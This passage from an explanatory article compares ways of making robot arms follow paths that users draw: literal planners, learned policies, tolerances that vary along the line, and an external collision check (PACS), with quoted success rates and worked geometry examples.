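The planner needs 3D positions and orientations, so it couldn't use a flat sketch. For the tests with human videos, Gu and colleagues tracked points on the person's thumb and index finger, located them in 3D with a depth image, and converted them into gripper poses. For the other tests, a language model wrote code that produced the poses. RT-Trajectory received the same paths as sketches.

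| Task and source of the path | Literal planner | Flat sketch | 2.5D sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking, from human videos | 42% | 94% | 100% |
| Folding a towel, from human videos | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Picking, from written code | 83% | 89% | 89% |
| Opening a drawer, from written code | 71% | 60% | 60% |

The towel figures come from only four videos, so the difference between one success and three could easily be chance. The drawer result could also be chance if it comes from about ten trials per method. The gap in picking from videos is much larger.

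The planner did about twice as well at picking when the paths came from code as when they came from videos. Gu and colleagues describe the code-generated paths as "precise and linear", since the prompt used to generate them was meant for a motion planner. The video paths were squiggly and contained hand-tracking errors. A planner that follows a path exactly reproduces its errors, while a learned policy can correct some of them by looking at the object and can try again after a failed grasp.

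Following a drawn path literally works better when the path is more accurate than the policy's corrections. If the path ends 3 centimetres from a cup's handle and the policy can find the handle to within 1 centimetre by sight, the policy does better. But if the user draws a 20-centimetre bend in the middle of the route with an error of 1 centimetre, and the policy reproduces only 70% of any bend, the policy passes 6 centimetres inside the line and a literal planner does better. Literal following may also suit opening a drawer, because the pull is a straight line in a fixed direction.

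None of these tests included a detour. A planner that follows the line literally would probably trace a detour well, but it would also trace a line drawn through the vase, and it would keep going if someone moved the vase into its path.

### One strictness for the whole line

A policy that can depart from the drawn line can correct a bad grasp, but it can also cut a corner. Suppose a user's line misses the cup's handle by 3 centimetres and later swings out 12 centimetres to pass the vase. The gripper must come within 1 centimetre of the handle, so the policy has to leave the line by at least 2 centimetres there. It must swing out at least 9 centimetres at the vase, so it can cut that corner by no more than 3.

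Let w again be how closely the policy follows the line. At the handle, the policy goes to where the camera shows the handle if w = 0 and to where the line ends if w = 1, so the error is 3w centimetres. The grasp works only if w is at most 1/3. At the vase, the arm swings out 12w centimetres and w must be at least 3/4, so no single value works in both places.

The user needs a tolerance that varies along the line, perhaps 2 centimetres beside the vase and 5 near the handle. Gu and colleagues suggested something close to this, with stricter enforcement near fragile objects. None of the systems here lets a user set such tolerances, but several implement parts of the idea.

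*Instructing Robots by Sketching* (2023) converts users' sketches into a time-varying probability distribution over motions. If someone draws the same motion several times, the distribution could be narrow where the drawings agree and wide where they differ. This would be a natural way for users to show where precision matters, although drawings can also agree by accident. The distribution describes how likely different motions are but doesn't forbid any of them.

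The guidance in Bucker, Anantharam and colleagues (2026), in *VG-Steer*, grows stricter near relevant objects. The software takes a successful earlier run as its reference and penalises departures from it:

L = ½ Σ wₙ (d − d*)²

Here d is a planned quantity such as the distance from the gripper to an object, d* is its value in the reference run, and the sum covers every such quantity at every step of the plan. The weight wₙ takes effect only as the gripper approaches the relevant object. At each refinement step, the software searches for the correction size that reduces the penalty most, and makes no correction if no size reduces it. This avoids using a fixed correction strength, which caused problems in Chen and colleagues' tests.

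Bucker and colleagues measure distances from the objects themselves, which could resolve much of the conflict between the grasp and the detour. The end of the path would move with the handle, and the bend with the vase. But the reference path is an earlier robot run, not a drawing, and a vision-language model chooses which objects matter for the task, so it might leave out a vase that the robot isn't supposed to touch. The penalty is also still a preference, so giving the vase a higher weight wouldn't guarantee any clearance.

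Wang and colleagues tried something stricter for part of a motion. A user could take hold of the gripper and move it, which fixed the first stretch of the path exactly, and the policy then continued from there. In a toy kitchen with a real arm, they compared this with letting the user click on a point in the camera image, which steered the policy by stochastic sampling:

| Result | No steering | Clicking on a point | Moving the gripper |
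|---|---|---|---|
| Did what the user intended | 38% | 71% | 89% |
| Carried out a valid action successfully | 90% | 73% | 37% |
| Did both | 34% | 55% | 30% |

Moving the gripper gave the user the most control, but in 59% of cases the robot attempted the intended action and failed. The user had often left the arm in a position unfamiliar to the policy. Making the arm follow the line strictly around a vase could cause the same problem. The arm would pass the vase as drawn, but the policy would then have to reach the mat from a position that appeared in few demonstrations.

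### A check outside the policy

Training and steering change which movements a policy is likely to produce, but they don't rule out unlikely ones, and showing that a movement is rare may take an impractical number of successful trials. A separate program can check each proposed movement before it reaches the motors and reject any that would break a stated limit. The guarantee then comes from the check and not from what the policy has learned, which is also true of methods that build the check into the generation process.

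Checking only the planned points doesn't guarantee that the robot will stay out of forbidden areas. One method in Chen and colleagues' comparison edited every plan until its points were clear of these areas, but the robot still entered one in 24% to 28% of the block-pushing episodes. The edited plans ran along the edges of the forbidden areas, and the controller couldn't track them exactly.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, describe a check that allows for such errors. Their system, PACS, turns each batch of actions from a policy into a smooth path. Up to a thousand times per second, a program considers the next short stretch of that path followed by an emergency stop. It calculates all the space that the arm could occupy during this motion and all the space that nearby objects could reach in the same time. If the two don't overlap, the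 arm continues. If they do, the arm carries out the last stop that passed the check. Since the arm starts in a safe state and always has a checked stop available, it can remain safe at every step. (A looser version permits contact at low enough energy.)

The guarantee requires the positions of the objects with a known maximum error, limits on their speed and acceleration, the sensor delay, the shape of the arm, and a limit on how far the arm can stray from its commanded path. If any of these is wrong, the arm could hit something that the calculation showed to be out of reach.

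Römer and colleagues tested PACS on three simulated tasks with a ball moving around the table. The unprotected policy succeeded in 91% of runs on average. With PACS, it succeeded in 69% under the rule against contact and 72% under the looser rule. A second unprotected version, apparently PACS with the check turned off, averaged 70%, so most of the loss probably comes from PACS's new way of converting actions into motion, not from the stops. A filter that pushes the arm away from obstacles reduced success to 4%. Römer and colleagues argue that such filters push the arm into situations unlike those in the policy's training, whereas PACS only changes how fast the arm moves along its path. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) similarly keeps a car's planned steering and adjusts only its acceleration.

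PACS keeps the arm on the policy's path, which isn't necessarily the one the user drew. If the policy plans to pass the vase on the near side, the arm will pass it on that side without a collision. To enforce a drawing, the program would have to check that the arm can always stop within a tolerance of the drawn line. The line would then be a constraint even if the policy treated it as a hint.

Such a program needs the depth of every point on the line and the shape of everything that moves. That includes the elbow and the cup, which it would have to check separately for collisions with the vase.

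Measurement errors reduce the tolerance. In the earlier scene, an arm that traces the line perfectly leaves 3 centimetres between the gripper and the vase. If the camera's angle estimate is off by half a degree, a point 1 metre away shifts by about 0.9 centimetres. If the arm can also stray 0.5 centimetres from its commanded path, 1.6 centimetres remain for stopping. An arm that decelerates at 2 m/s² could then approach the vase at no more than about 0.25 m/s, even if it reacted instantly.

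Stopping also works less well for a drawn line than for a moving obstacle. When PACS stops for a person's hand, the hand usually moves away and the arm can continue, but the limit around a drawn line stays in place. A policy that plans to cut the corner will bring the arm to the edge of the tolerance, receive nearly the same camera image, and probably output the same movement again. If it samples its movements at random, it may eventually output one that stays within the limit. Otherwise, the arm holds the cup in mid-air until somebody draws a new line or takes over.
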